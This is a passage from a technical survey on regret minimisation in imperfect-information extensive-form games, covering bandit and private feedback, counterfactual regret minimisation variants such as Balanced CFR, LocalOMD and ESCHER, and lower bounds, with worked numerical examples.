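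The certified gap shrinks at a rate of $\sqrt{\log T/T}$. Zhang and Sandholm prove that no algorithm can do better if the failure probability must also shrink as a power of $1/T$. In their experiments, their algorithm produced useful certificates after exploring only a small fraction of the tree.

Another way to use a model is posterior sampling, which Zhou and colleagues applied to these games in 2020. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the games it might be playing. It repeatedly draws a game from this distribution, computes policies for it, and updates the distribution with what it observes.

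Both approaches assume the game stays the same. If a dealer changes the odds between episodes, frequencies from earlier episodes no longer describe the current game, so a certificate based on them can be wrong. The regret bounds of IXOMD and Adaptive FTRL still hold.

### When the learner sees only its total payoff

Sometimes a learner has to hand over a complete plan and later receives only a single number, for example because the plan runs somewhere else or the other side withholds the path of play for privacy reasons. *Bandit Linear Optimization for Sequential Decision Making and Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Schmucker and Sandholm, 2021) gives an algorithm for this setting. Before each episode, the learner draws a plan $y^t$ by choosing an action at every infoset according to its policy. It then sees only the total loss $\langle y^t,\ell^t\rangle$.

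This makes it hard to tell which action caused the loss. In the first episode of the earlier example with a changing opponent, the loss entries for a and b were 0.4 and 0.2 at $x_3$, 0 and 0.3 at $x_4$, and 0.1 and 0.1 at $x_5$. If a uniform learner faced this loss vector many times, its plans with R and "a at $x_3$" would lose 0.65 on average, and those with R and "b at $x_3$" would lose 0.45. The difference of 0.2 equals the difference between the two entries at $x_3$, because the choices at $x_4$ and $x_5$ are independent of the one at $x_3$ and so add the same average loss to both groups of plans.

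The learner cannot recover the individual entries, because adding 0.1 to both entries at $x_3$ and subtracting 0.1 from both entries at $x_5$ would leave the total loss of every plan unchanged. Minimizing regret doesn't require the individual entries, since regret depends only on differences between policies' total losses.

Farina and colleagues turn this comparison into an estimate that needs only one episode:

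$$\tilde\ell^t=\langle y^t,\ell^t\rangle\,C^{-}y^t+b^t,\qquad C=\mathbb E\bigl[y^t(y^t)^\top\bigr].$$

The matrix $C$ contains the probability that each pair of actions appears in the same plan. If $C$ were invertible, $C^{-1}y^t(y^t)^\top\ell^t$ would average to $\ell^t$, so the estimate would be unbiased with $b^t=0$. The sequence-form constraints make $C$ singular, so the algorithm uses a generalised inverse $C^-$, which still gives an unbiased estimate of the difference in loss between any two policies. The vector $b^t$ keeps the estimates non-negative without changing these differences on average. With a single infoset, the estimate is the same as in Exp3.

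The algorithm passes the estimate to mirror descent with a weighted dilated entropy. It uses the tree structure of $C$ to avoid general matrix calculations, so each episode takes time of order $A_{\mathcal X}$. An earlier method by Abernethy, Hazan and Rakhlin takes cubic time.

For every fixed policy $\mu$ and total losses between 0 and 1, the expected regret relative to $\mu$ is at most

$$2\bigl(\varphi(\mu)+\sqrt{3D}\bigr)A_{\mathcal X}^{3/2}\sqrt T,$$

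where $\varphi$ is the regulariser and $D$ is the depth of the learner's tree. The constant is large. For a million hands of Kuhn poker, the bound exceeds a million for every deterministic policy, so it is vacuous.

### Why a bound in expectation is not enough

Farina and colleagues bound only the pseudo-regret. As in Exp3, individual estimates can be arbitrarily large. The proof still works in expectation because it measures each estimate in a norm that gives little weight to rarely played actions, and the expected squared norm is at most $4A_{\mathcal X}^3$.

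A bound on pseudo-regret does not guarantee that self-play produces an approximate equilibrium. Farina and colleagues warn that when two learners with such a bound play each other, their average regrets might not converge to zero.

Against a fixed opponent, expected regret equals pseudo-regret. The paper's experiments use such an opponent, which always plays the same equilibrium policy. Across 100 runs per game, the new algorithm had lower regret than the method of Abernethy and colleagues in a small matrix game, Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and a small version of the card game Goofspiel. In the two larger games, Leduc poker and Goofspiel, each iteration of the older method took about a thousand times as long as an iteration of the new algorithm.

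Farina and colleagues also tested a version of Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation (described in the next section) that received the full path of play. Their algorithm, which received less information, did better in the matrix game and Kuhn poker but worse in Goofspiel and Leduc poker.

### Games as shortest-path problems

Maiti and colleagues obtain a high-probability bound for total-payoff feedback by turning the game into a shortest-path problem. In each round, the learner picks a path through a directed graph without cycles, and an adversary assigns a loss to every edge. The learner sees only the total loss of its path.

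The conversion to such a graph places the learner's alternative actions on parallel branches and places in series the infosets that chance and the opponent choose between. The learner chooses between L and R, so these are separate branches. Chance and the opponent determine which of $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ the learner reaches after R, so the branch for R passes through all three in turn, with a choice between a and b at each. A path through the graph is therefore a complete plan. The five-infoset tree has two paths with L and eight with R, one for each corner of the polytope of sequence forms. In a single episode, only the edge for the action that ended the game has a nonzero loss, so the path's total loss is the loss the learner suffered.

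The next problem is to estimate the loss of a plan that the learner did not play. Consider the path "R, then a at all three infosets", and average the total loss of a uniform learner over all the paths that use a given edge or pass through a given point:

| Edge or point on the path | Average total loss |
|---|---|
| Edge R | 0.55 |
| Point before $x_3$ | 0.55 |
| Edge a at $x_3$ | 0.65 |
| Point before $x_4$ | 0.55 |
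| Edge a at $x_4$ | 0.40 |
| Point before $x_5$ | 0.55 |
| Edge a at $x_5$ | 0.55 |

The averages at the edges add up to 2.15 and those at the points to 1.65. The difference, 0.5, is the true loss of the plan (0.4 at $x_3$, 0 at $x_4$ and 0.1 at $x_5$). The average at an edge is the sum of the average loss before it, its own loss and the average loss after it, while the average at a point includes only the average losses before and after it. Subtracting the points from the edges therefore always cancels everything except the losses of the edges on the path.

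After one episode with total loss $\ell$, the estimate is $(1+\ell)/\Pr(e)$ for each edge $e$ on the chosen path, $(1-\ell)/\Pr(v)$ for each point $v$ between the path's two ends, and zero elsewhere. The added 1 keeps all the estimates non-negative, since Maiti and colleagues allow total losses between $-1$ and 1. It also increases each path's estimated loss by an amount that depends on the path's number of edges, so the algorithm pads shorter paths with dummy entries to make the increase the same for every path.

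With non-negative estimates of this form, the algorithm can add IX constants to the denominators, as in IXOMD. Combining this with follow-the-regularised-leader and Tsallis entropy gives, with high probability, regret of order $\sqrt{KET}$ up to logarithms, where $E$ is the number of edges and $K$ is the length of the longest path.

A path can be very long, because it passes through every infoset that the plan might reach. Maiti and colleagues therefore add shortcuts. At each point, they mark the incoming edge used by the most paths from the start. Whenever a path enters a point by an unmarked edge, the number of ways to reach its current position at least doubles. A path therefore uses at most $\log_2S$ unmarked edges, where $S$ is the total number of paths in the graph. The shortcuts replace each stretch of marked edges with two edges, so every path has length of order $\log S$. The number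 of edges grows by at most a logarithmic factor.

The final regret bound is of order $\sqrt{ZT\log S}$, up to logarithms in the size of the graph, where $Z$ is the number of possible endings in the learner's tree. It holds with high probability against an adaptive adversary. The best earlier bound of this kind for an efficient algorithm was of order $Z^2\sqrt T$. Two learners who see only their own total payoffs can therefore find an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. If their trees have the same size, this takes on the order of $Z\log S/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

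The factor $\log S$ reflects the information lost when the learner sees only the total loss. Suppose chance picks one of $m$ infosets with equal probability, and each infoset has two actions whose losses differ by $g$. With trajectory feedback, the learner needs order $1/g^2$ visits to an infoset to find the better action there, which takes order $m/g^2$ episodes. A learner who sees only the total loss has to detect a difference of $g/m$ in its average, which takes order $m^2/g^2$ episodes. This is larger by a factor of $m$, which equals $\log_2 S$ in this example. For general graphs, Maiti and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their result up to logarithms.

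The algorithm needs the whole tree in advance and must solve a convex optimisation problem after every episode. Solving it takes polynomial time, but is much slower than the single pass through the tree in Farina and colleagues' algorithm.

### Keeping the feedback private

In some applications, the player sees the path but should not reveal it. In *Differential Privacy in the Extensive-Form Bandit Problem*, Pasteris, Savani and Turocy (2026) study a server that sends a plan to a different user in each episode. The user plays the game, sees the path and the loss, and sends back a report. The server uses the reports to improve its policy, but no report should reveal much about what chance and the opponent did.

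The formal requirement is local differential privacy. For a privacy parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, no set of possible reports may be more than $e^\alpha$ times as likely under one behaviour of chance and the opponent as under another. A smaller $\alpha$ means more privacy, and with $\alpha=0.5$ the factor is about 1.65.

The algorithm, DP-EFB, works as follows:

1. The server draws a reduced plan from its current policy. A reduced plan leaves out the infosets that its own earlier actions rule out.
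2. The user plays the plan and suffers a loss between 0 and 1.
3. For every action in the plan, the user draws independent noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $2/\alpha$. The user adds the loss to the noise for the last action actually taken and reports all the numbers.
4. The server divides each reported number by the probability that the plan contains that action, plus an IX constant. It then updates its policy by mirror descent with dilated entropy.

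The noise hides both the loss and the path. In the five-infoset tree, a user whose plan includes R reports four numbers, one for R and one for each of the three infosets after it. If chance had led to $x_4$ instead of $x_3$, the loss would have moved from one of these numbers to another. With Laplace noise of this scale, that move changes the likelihood of a report by a factor of at most $e^{\alpha/2}$ for each of the two numbers, or $e^\alpha$ in total.

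For $\alpha=0.5$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 5.7, while the loss is at most 1. A report can also be negative, which never happens with ordinary losses. After division by a small probability, a large negative number could make an action look extremely good. The IX constants prevent this. They are larger in bigger parts of the tree, in proportion to weights $\beta(a)$ that satisfy

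$$\sum_{a\in\sigma}\frac1{\beta(a)}=1$$

for every reduced plan $\sigma$. In the five-infoset tree, $\beta$ is 3 for L, 7 for R, 1.5 for the actions at $x_2$ and 3.5 for the other six actions. A plan with L gives $1/3+1/1.5=1$, and a plan with R gives $1/7+3/3.5=1$. As long as no noise term is unusually large, this equation ensures that a single report can raise the weight of any plan by at most a factor of $e$.

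Write $S$ for the number of reduced plans, which is also the number of paths in the graph of Maiti and colleagues. The expected regret of DP-EFB is at most

$$1+2\sqrt{\left(\frac{6\ln T}{\alpha}+\frac{9(e-2)}{\alpha^2}\right)A_{\mathcal X}\ln(S)\,T},$$

or order $\sqrt{A_{\mathcal X}\ln(S)\,T}/\alpha$ up to logarithms. In Kuhn poker, the first player has three reduced plans for each card (bet, check and fold, check and call), so $S=27$. For a million hands, the bound is about 174,000 with $\alpha=0.5$ and 483,000 with $\alpha=0.1$.

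The server must know the tree in advance, but each update is fast. It takes about as long as sending the plan to the user, up to a factor logarithmic in the number of actions per infoset.

Algorithms that use only the total payoff could also be made private, since the user would have to disguise just one number. Pasteris and colleagues conjecture that an existing technique for private bandits would work with both algorithms described above. The private version of Farina and colleagues' algorithm would have a much larger regret bound than DP-EFB. For Maiti and colleagues' algorithm, the bound would be worse only by logarithmic factors, but each episode would take time of order $A_{\mathcal X}^3$.

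The guarantee for DP-EFB assumes an oblivious adversary, so it does not cover self-play, where each player's policy depends on the other's earlier actions. Two servers running DP-EFB against each other are therefore not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

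## Counterfactual regret and separate sampling policies

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) runs a small, separate learner at each infoset, whereas mirror descent updates one policy for the whole tree. Zinkevich and colleagues introduced CFR in 2007. According to *ESCHER* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2022), every superhuman poker program up to that point used an advanced variant of it. The methods in this section combine CFR or mirror descent with separate rules for exploring, so many of their guarantees apply to policies that the learner computes but does not play while it explores.

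### One learner per infoset

The learner at infoset $x$ chooses only among the actions there, but it has to take into account what happens afterwards. CFR therefore gives it the counterfactual loss

$$L^t(x,a)=\ell^t(x,a)+\sum_{(x',a')}\mu^t_{h+1:h'}(x',a')\,\ell^t(x',a'),$$

where $h$ is the step of $x$, the sum runs over all later pairs that can follow $(x,a)$, and $\mu^t_{h+1:h'}(x',a')$ is the product of the learner's action probabilities after step $h$. The loss is "counterfactual" because it assumes that the learner has played every action leading to $x$, even if its actual policy rarely does so. Chance and the opponent keep their real probabilities, which are already part of $\ell^t$.

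The local regret at $x$ compares the local learner's total counterfactual loss with that of the best fixed action there. In the earlier example with two episodes against a changing opponent, a uniform learner gets these totals:

| Infoset | Total for L or a | Total for R or b | Learner's total | Local regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.025 | 0.025 |
| $x_2$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
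| $x_3$ | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| $x_4$ | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $x_5$ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The local regrets bound the regret of the whole policy. In the form that Bai and colleagues prove,

$$\mathfrak R^T\le\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{\mu}\sum_{x\text{ at step }h}\mu_{1:h-1}(x',a')\,\mathfrak R^T(x),$$

where $(x',a')$ is the parent of $x$ and $\mathfrak R^T(x)$ is its local regret. In the example, the first step contributes 0.025. The second contributes $0.02+0.25+0=0.27$, because a policy that plays R can reach $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. The bound is 0.295, and the true regret was 0.245.

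The proof replaces the learner's policy with the comparison policy one step at a time, starting at the top of the tree. Switching to R at $x_1$ raises the total loss from 1.025 to 1.05, and switching to the best actions at the second step then lowers it to 0.78. The regret is therefore $-0.025+0.27$. The bound is larger because it uses the best policy for each step separately, here L at the first step and R at the second.

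If every local learner has regret of order $\sqrt T$, so does the whole policy. Many algorithms can serve as local learners, including Hedge and regret matching. Hedge multiplies each action's probability by $e^{-\eta\times\text{loss}}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much less the learner would have lost by playing that action, and it plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. After the first episode of the example, the total at $x_1$ is $+0.025$ for L and $-0.025$ for R, so regret matching plays L with certainty in the second episode.

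Regret matching has no learning rate to tune, and a program can skip parts of the tree that it currently plays with probability zero. Multiplying all losses at an infoset by the same positive constant also doesn't change the strategy that regret matching produces, and ESCHER uses this property.

### Sampling the counterfactual losses

Computing exact counterfactual losses requires a pass through the whole game tree in every iteration. In 2009, Lanctot and colleagues proposed Monte Carlo CFR, which gives the local learners unbiased estimates instead. One version, external sampling, samples actions for chance and the opponent but tries all of the learner's own actions, so it needs a simulator that can return to an earlier point in the game.

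Outcome sampling needs only one episode and so works with trajectory feedback. Suppose the learner explores with a sampling policy $\mu^s$ while the opponent plays its current policy. If the learner visits $x$ and plays $a$ there, the estimate of $L^t(x,a)$ is a sum over the losses from that point on, each multiplied by

$$\frac{\text{probability under }\mu^t\text{ of the actions after }(x,a)}{\text{probability under }\mu^s\text{ of all the actions so far}}.$$

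Dividing by the sampling probabilities is ordinary importance weighting. The numerator is needed because the counterfactual loss is defined for a learner who continues with $\mu^t$, not $\mu^s$. Uniform sampling again gives a weight of 1,024 for the last of ten binary choices.

### Balanced CFR

Bai and colleagues combine this approach with their balanced policies, which explore each action in proportion to the number of infosets that can follow it. Their algorithm, Balanced CFR, needs $H$ episodes per round, one for each layer of the tree. The opponent must keep the same policy $\nu^t$ throughout the round.

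1. In episode $h$, the learner plays the balanced policy for layer $h$ up to and including step $h$, and its current policy $\mu^t$ after that.
2. It adds up the losses from step $h$ to the end of the episode and divides by $\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}(x_h,a_h)$. This is its estimate of the counterfactual loss at the pair $(x_h,a_h)$. All other estimates for layer $h$ are zero.
3. After all $H$ episodes, it updates the policy at the visited infoset of each layer with Hedge, using the local learning rate $\eta\,\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}(x_h,a_h)$.

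Because the learner continues with $\mu^t$ after step $h$, the estimate needs no correction for later actions. The remaining weight divides the estimate, but the local learning rate multiplies it by the same number, so the weight cancels in the update. The learner therefore multiplies the probability of $a_h$ by $e^{-\eta\times\text{observed loss}}$ and rescales.

This example uses the five-infoset tree with $\eta=0.2$ and a uniform current policy. If the learner plays R in the first episode of a round and ends with a loss of 1, the probability of R falls from 0.5 to 0.45. That episode changes nothing at the second step. If the learner reaches $x_3$ in the second episode, plays a and again loses 1, the probability of a at $x_3$ also falls to 0.45. This second episode changes nothing at $x_1$.

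The error in the estimates is where balancing helps. For each pair $(x,a)$ at step $h$, the variance of the estimate in a round is at most $H^2p^{\nu^t}_{1:h}(x)/\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}(x,a)$. Freedman's inequality, which bounds sums of random terms by their variance, then limits the total overestimate of the counterfactual loss to

$$\lambda H^2\sum_tp^{\nu^t}_{1:h}(x)+\frac{\iota}{\lambda\,\mu^{\star,h}_{1:h}(x,a)}$$

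for any fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and $1/H$, where $\iota$ is a logarithm. Weighting these errors by a comparison policy and adding them up over all layers gives at most $\lambda H^3T+XA\iota/\lambda$. The first term uses the fact that reach probabilities at each step sum to 1, and the second uses the balancing property. With the best $\lambda$, the sum is $2\sqrt{H^3XAT\iota}$ when $T$ is large. The other parts of the proof have the same order.

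In self-play, each round also contains $H$ episodes in which the opponent explores. With $H=2$, a round looks like this:

| Episode | Learner | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform at step 1, then $\mu^t$ | $\nu^t$ |
| 2 | Balanced policy for layer 2 | $\nu^t$ |
| 3 | $\mu^t$ | Uniform at step 1, then $\nu^t$ |
| 4 | $\mu^t$ | Balanced policy for layer 2 |

To reach an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, the players need on the order of $H^3(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, or $H^4(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. This episode count is $H$ times the guarantee for Balanced OMD. Replacing Hedge with regret matching increases it to order $H^4(XA^2+YB^2)/\varepsilon^2$, with an extra factor of $A$ in the learner's term and $B$ in the opponent's.

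### Played and maintained policies

The bound for Balanced CFR applies to $\mu^1,\dots,\mu^T$, the policies that the algorithm maintains, but the algorithm plays different policies in the exploring episodes. Bai and colleagues point out that the bound is therefore not strictly a bound on regret, and that the same is true of all earlier guarantees for Monte Carlo CFR.

The difference can be large. In the five-infoset tree, suppose every episode with L has a loss of 0 and every episode with R has a loss of 1. The maintained policy soon plays L almost all the time, but the learner plays R with probability 1/2 in the first episode of each round and 3/4 in the second. Its average loss is therefore 0.625 per episode, however long it learns, while the best fixed policy has a loss of 0.

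This doesn't matter when someone simulates both players to find an equilibrium, because losses during exploration have no consequences and the conversion from regret to equilibrium applies to the pairs $(\mu^t,\nu^t)$ even if the players never use them against each other.

Against a live adversary, the learner's losses during exploration count toward its regret. The learner also cannot make the opponent hold $\nu^t$ fixed while it gathers data. An opponent that knows the schedule could play one policy in the first episode of every round and another in the second, so the estimates for different layers would reflect different opponent policies. *Model-Free Online Learning in Unknown Sequential Decision Making Problems and Games* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) argues that self-play methods in general cannot freeze the opponent and explore separately, because each interaction may change the opponent's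 behaviour.

### Exploring during real play

Farina and Sandholm's own algorithm therefore mixes exploration into the policy it plays, and its regret bound includes the losses from exploring. At the start of episode $t$, the learner chooses with probability $\beta^t$ to follow an exploration policy for the whole episode. Otherwise, it follows the recommendations of its local learners. It creates a local learner whenever it reaches a new infoset, so it doesn't need to know the tree in advance.

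Tossing the coin once per episode avoids a problem with an online version of Monte Carlo CFR that Lanctot and colleagues had briefly suggested. Their version explores with a small probability $\epsilon$ at every decision, so a path with $d$ decisions may have a probability of only order $\epsilon^d$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $d=10$, that is one in ten billion, and the bound on the estimation error grows with the inverse of this probability. Farina and Sandholm also note that the proposal did not account for the losses caused by exploring.

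With one coin toss, every path has at least $\beta^t$ times its probability under the exploration policy. For total payoffs between 0 and 1, the cost of estimating and exploring is at most

$$\frac{1+c}{\beta^T}\sqrt{2T\log(2/\delta)}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta^t$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. More exploration shrinks the first term and increases the second. Setting $\beta^t$ to order $t^{-1/4}$ makes both of order $T^{3/4}$, and the regret of the local learners is no larger than that. With $\beta^t=t^{-1/4}$, the learner explores in about 42,000 of the first million episodes.

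The constant $c$ depends on the exploration policy. It is at most $A_{\mathcal X}$ if the learner explores each action in proportion to the number of endings that follow it, but this requires knowing the tree. Uniform exploration always works, but $c$ can then be as large as the product of the numbers of actions along a path, which is 1,024 for ten binary choices.

This was the first algorithm with a high-probability guarantee of sublinear regret in an unknown tree, even against an adaptive adversary. However, it finds equilibria slowly. Its average regret is of order $T^{-1/4}$, so reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes order $1/\varepsilon^4$ episodes, and each extra decimal place takes 10,000 times as many. Farina and Sandholm did not know whether regret of order $\sqrt T$ was possible. IXOMD, which does not explore deliberately, achieved it later the same year.

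### LocalOMD

*Local and adaptive mirror descents in extensive-form games* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) returns to self-play with separate exploration, but needs only two episodes per round. In one, the learner plays a fixed sampling policy $\mu^s$ against the opponent's current policy $\nu^t$. In the other, the opponent plays its own sampling policy against the learner's current policy $\mu^t$. Each player updates its policy using only the episode in which it explored.

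Their algorithm, LocalOMD, starts at the end of the learner's path with $q_{H+1}=0$ and works backwards. At each visited infoset $x_h$, it assigns the played action the loss

$$\tilde\ell_h=\frac{\ell_h+q_{h+1}}{\mu^s(a_h\mid x_h)},$$

where $\ell_h$ is the loss the learner observed at that step, and gives the other actions a loss of zero. It then performs a mirror descent step over the actions at $x_h$ alone. The smallest value of the function that this step minimises becomes $q_h$, which summarises the losses from step $h$ on and goes into the calculation one step higher.

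The denominator contains only the probability of the current action. In the ten-choice example with uniform sampling, it is 1/2 at every step, rather than falling to $1/1{,}024$ at the last. LocalOMD is still mirror descent on the whole tree with ordinary importance-weighted losses. Its dilated regulariser weights each infoset by the inverse of the sampling policy's probability of playing towards it, which cancels the importance weights for earlier actions. The cancellation relies on the sampling policy $\mu^s$ being fixed, and Fiegel and colleagues leave open whether a similar approach is possible for a learner that explores with its current policy.

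Later actions still have some effect on $q_h$, which can be as large as $\mu^t(a_h\mid x_h)/\mu^s(a_h\mid x_h)$ times $\ell_h+q_{h+1}$. These ratios multiply up the tree, so $q_h$ can become large if the current policy strongly prefers actions that the sampling policy rarely plays.

How well a sampling policy explores depends on

$$\kappa(\mu^s)=\max_{\mu}\sum_{x,a}\frac{\mu_{1:h}(x,a)}{\mu^s_{1:h}(x,a)},$$

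which bounds the variance of the loss estimates for the policy that is hardest to evaluate. The learner can compute it from the bottom of the tree upwards with the recursion

$$\kappa(\mu^s\mid x)=\max_a\frac{1}{\mu^s(a\mid x)}\Bigl(1+\sum_{x'}\kappa(\mu^s\mid x')\Bigr),$$

where $x'$ ranges over the infosets directly after $(x,a)$. Adding up the values at the possible first infosets gives $\kappa(\mu^s)$.

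In the five-infoset tree, suppose the sampling policy plays L with probability 0.3 and R with probability 0.7, and then chooses uniformly. Each second-step infoset has value $1/0.5=2$. At $x_1$, the expression is $(1+2)/0.3=10$ for L and $(1+2+2+2)/0.7=10$ for R, so $\kappa=10$. This equals $A_{\mathcal X}$, and no sampling policy has a smaller $\kappa$. The probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 are proportional to the number of actions on each side, which is three for L and seven for R, counting L and R themselves.

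| Probability of L and R when sampling | Expression for L | Expression for R | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 12 | 9.3 | 12 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The middle row is the balanced policy for layer 2, which ignores the two actions at $x_1$ when it counts.

This example update uses local learning rates of $0.2/\kappa(\mu^s\mid x)$, which is 0.02 at $x_1$ and 0.1 at $x_3$. The learner, whose current policy is uniform, samples R, reaches $x_3$, plays a and loses 1. The weighted loss at $x_3$ is $1/0.5=2$, and the probability of a there falls from 0.5 to 0.450. The value passed up to $x_1$ is $q_2=0.95$, slightly below the actual loss because the policy at $x_3$ has just improved. At $x_1$ the weighted loss is $0.95/0.7=1.36$, and the probability of R falls from 0.5 to 0.493.

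With Shannon entropy and suitable learning rates of this form, the regret of the maintained policies is at most

$$(4+2\sqrt3)\,H^{3/2}\sqrt{\log(A)\,\iota\,\kappa(\mu^s)\,T},\qquad\iota=\log\frac{2(A_{\mathcal X}+1)}{\delta},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With the best sampling policies, the two players need order $H^3(A_{\mathcal X}+B_{\mathcal Y})/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithms, which saves a factor of $H$ compared with Balanced CFR.

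The number of episodes this bound requires is proportional to $\kappa$, so a poor sampling policy can require many more episodes. In the earlier game with ten decisions to stop or go on, $A_{\mathcal X}$ is 65, counting 20 actions at the ten decisions and 45 forced moves after stopping. Uniform sampling has $\kappa=2{,}046$, about 31 times $A_{\mathcal X}$.

A learner can also use learning rates that shrink with the number of visits to each infoset. Plain mirror descent can then have regret that grows linearly in $T$, so LocalOMD pulls the policy towards the starting policy whenever a learning rate falls. This restores regret of order $\sqrt T$ for any sampling policy that plays every action with positive probability. These learning rates do not have to be calculated in advance, but the constants in the bound still depend on the game and the sampling policy.

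### ESCHER

ESCHER removes all importance weights from CFR. McAleer and colleagues start from the weight used in outcome sampling, which has one part that corrects for the actions leading to an infoset and another that corrects for the actions after it.

The learner always explores with the same sampling policy so that it can drop the part of the weights for earlier actions. Without this part, the estimated regrets at an infoset are on average the true regrets multiplied by a constant, the sampling policy's probability of playing the learner's actions that lead there. The local learners use regret matching, so this constant does not change their choices.

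ESCHER removes the part for later actions by not using the outcome of the episode. At each infoset the learner reaches, an oracle gives the expected payoff of every available action, given the true hidden state and both players' current policies. The estimated regret for not having played an action is its expected payoff minus that of the current policy.

In Kuhn poker, suppose a player holds the Queen, has checked and faces a bet, and its current policy calls 40% of the time. On the 0-to-1 scale, calling is worth 1 against the Jack and 0 against the King, and folding is always worth 1/4. If the opponent has the Jack, the current policy is worth 0.55, so the estimated regret is 0.45 for calling and $-0.30$ for folding. If the opponent has the King, the policy is worth 0.15, so the estimated regret is $-0.15$ for calling and 0.10 for folding. If the opponent bets a third of the time with the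 Jack and always with the King, a bet is three times as likely to come from the King as from the Jack, so both regrets average zero.

With an exact oracle, ESCHER's maintained policies have regret of order $\sqrt T$ with high probability. The constant depends on the game and grows as the sampling policy's smallest probability of playing towards an infoset shrinks. The oracle is a strong assumption because it requires access to the opponent's cards and policy and must evaluate actions that nobody took, so the guarantee does not apply to a learner with trajectory feedback.

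In practice, ESCHER trains a neural network to predict these payoffs, using separate episodes in which the players follow their current policies. McAleer and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee that accounts for errors in the predictions. The training data must include the hidden states, which are available to a program that runs both sides of a game but not to a player at a real poker table.

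ESCHER's argument about constant factors does not apply to LocalOMD, because mirror descent behaves differently when the losses are rescaled. LocalOMD instead includes the factor in its regulariser, much as Balanced CFR includes it in the learning rates.

### What SIX-OMD proves

*Generalized Bandit Regret Minimizer Framework in Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Game* (Meng and Gao, 2022) claims a much smaller regret, of order $\sqrt{M_{\mathcal X}T}$, for the policies the learner actually plays. Here $M_{\mathcal X}$ is the largest number of infosets a single plan can play towards. In the five-infoset tree, $M_{\mathcal X}$ is 4, counting $x_1$ and the three infosets after R, while $A_{\mathcal X}$ is 10.

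SIX-OMD changes IXOMD in one respect. Before each episode, the learner draws a complete deterministic plan from its current policy and plays it. It then uses this plan's sequence form in the loss estimates instead of the current policy's. This plan's entries for the actions played are all 1, so the learner divides each observed loss by only $1+\gamma$.

The theorem bounds the regret of the sampled plans by

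$$\tilde M+\text{terms of order }\sqrt{M_{\mathcal X}T},$$

up to logarithms, where $\tilde M$ is a bound on the regret of the mirror descent algorithm inside SIX-OMD. Meng and Gao assume that $\tilde M$ is small, but they do not prove it for losses estimated from sampled plans. Without such a proof, the theorem does not establish the claimed rate.

The rate cannot hold in general. In a game with a single infoset and $A$ actions, $M_{\mathcal X}$ is 1, so the claimed regret would be of order $\sqrt T$ for any $A$, but the lower bound is of order $\sqrt{AT}$.

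Suppose the learner has one decision between action $a$, which always has a loss of 0.4, and action $b$, which always has a loss of 0.5. Every time the learner plays an action, SIX-OMD lowers that action's weight according to its loss, without correcting for how often the learner plays it. If the learner plays $a$ with probability $p$, the two actions lose weight equally fast when $0.4p=0.5(1-p)$, which gives $p=5/9$. With a small learning rate, the policy settles near this point. The learner then keeps playing the worse action in about four episodes out of nine, so its regret grows by about 0.044 per episode.

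## How many episodes are needed, in theory and in tests

Lower bounds show how much algorithms could still improve. Bai et al. and Fiegel et al. both derive theirs from the multi-armed bandit, a one-decision problem in which a player repeatedly picks one of $K$ slot-machine arms and sees only that arm's payoff.

### A bandit disguised as a game

Suppose every arm pays 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, except for one arm that pays 1 with probability $1/2+\Delta$. With 8 arms and 80,000 rounds, a learner that chooses uniformly at random tries each arm about 10,000 times. Each arm's average payoff then has a standard deviation of about 0.005, so the learner cannot reliably identify the better arm if $\Delta=0.005$. Compared with always choosing the better arm, it loses an average of 0.005 in each of the seven rounds out of eight when it chooses another arm, or about 350 in total.

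In general, trying each of the $K$ arms $T/K$ times leaves noise of order $\sqrt{K/T}$ in each arm's average. If $\Delta$ is of that size, the learner cannot reliably find the better arm, and its regret is of order $T\Delta=\sqrt{KT}$. For every algorithm, however it chooses the arms, and every $T\ge K$, some bandit with $K$ arms causes an expected regret of at least $c\sqrt{KT}$, where $c$ is a numerical constant.

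Bai and colleagues turn this bandit into a game with $H$ steps and $A$ actions per step. Every sequence of actions leads to its own infoset, there are no chance moves, and the only reward comes after the last step. With $H=3$ and $A=2$, there are $1+2+4=7$ infosets and eight complete sequences of actions, each acting as one arm.

A learner that did much better in all these games would also beat the bandit bound. Someone facing a bandit with $A^H$ arms could label each arm with a different sequence of $H$ actions and run the learner on an imaginary game. In each episode, they would pull the arm whose label matches the learner's actions and give the learner the payoff as its final reward. The regret would be the same in the game and the bandit.

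At least half of the infosets in such a tree belong to the last step, so $A^H$ is at least $XA/2$. The expected regret is therefore at least of order $\sqrt{XAT}$ when $T\ge XA$.

The same construction limits how quickly two players can find an equilibrium. Finding an arm within $\varepsilon$ of the best among $K$ arms takes order $K/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, because each arm needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries. This gives order $XA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes if only the learner's actions matter, and order $YB/\varepsilon^2$ if only the opponent's do. An algorithm that has to work in both games needs at least the larger number, which is at least half the sum, so the lower bound is of order $(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$.

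Bai and colleagues also mention a simpler construction based on contextual bandits. Chance deals the learner one of $X$ cards, and the learner takes one of $A$ actions, whose average payoffs depend on the card. Each card is a separate bandit with about $T/X$ rounds, so it contributes regret of order $\sqrt{AT/X}$. Summing over the $X$ cards gives $\sqrt{XAT}$ again. This version has only one step and works for any $X$, whereas the full tree needs $X=1+A+\dots+A^{H-1}$.

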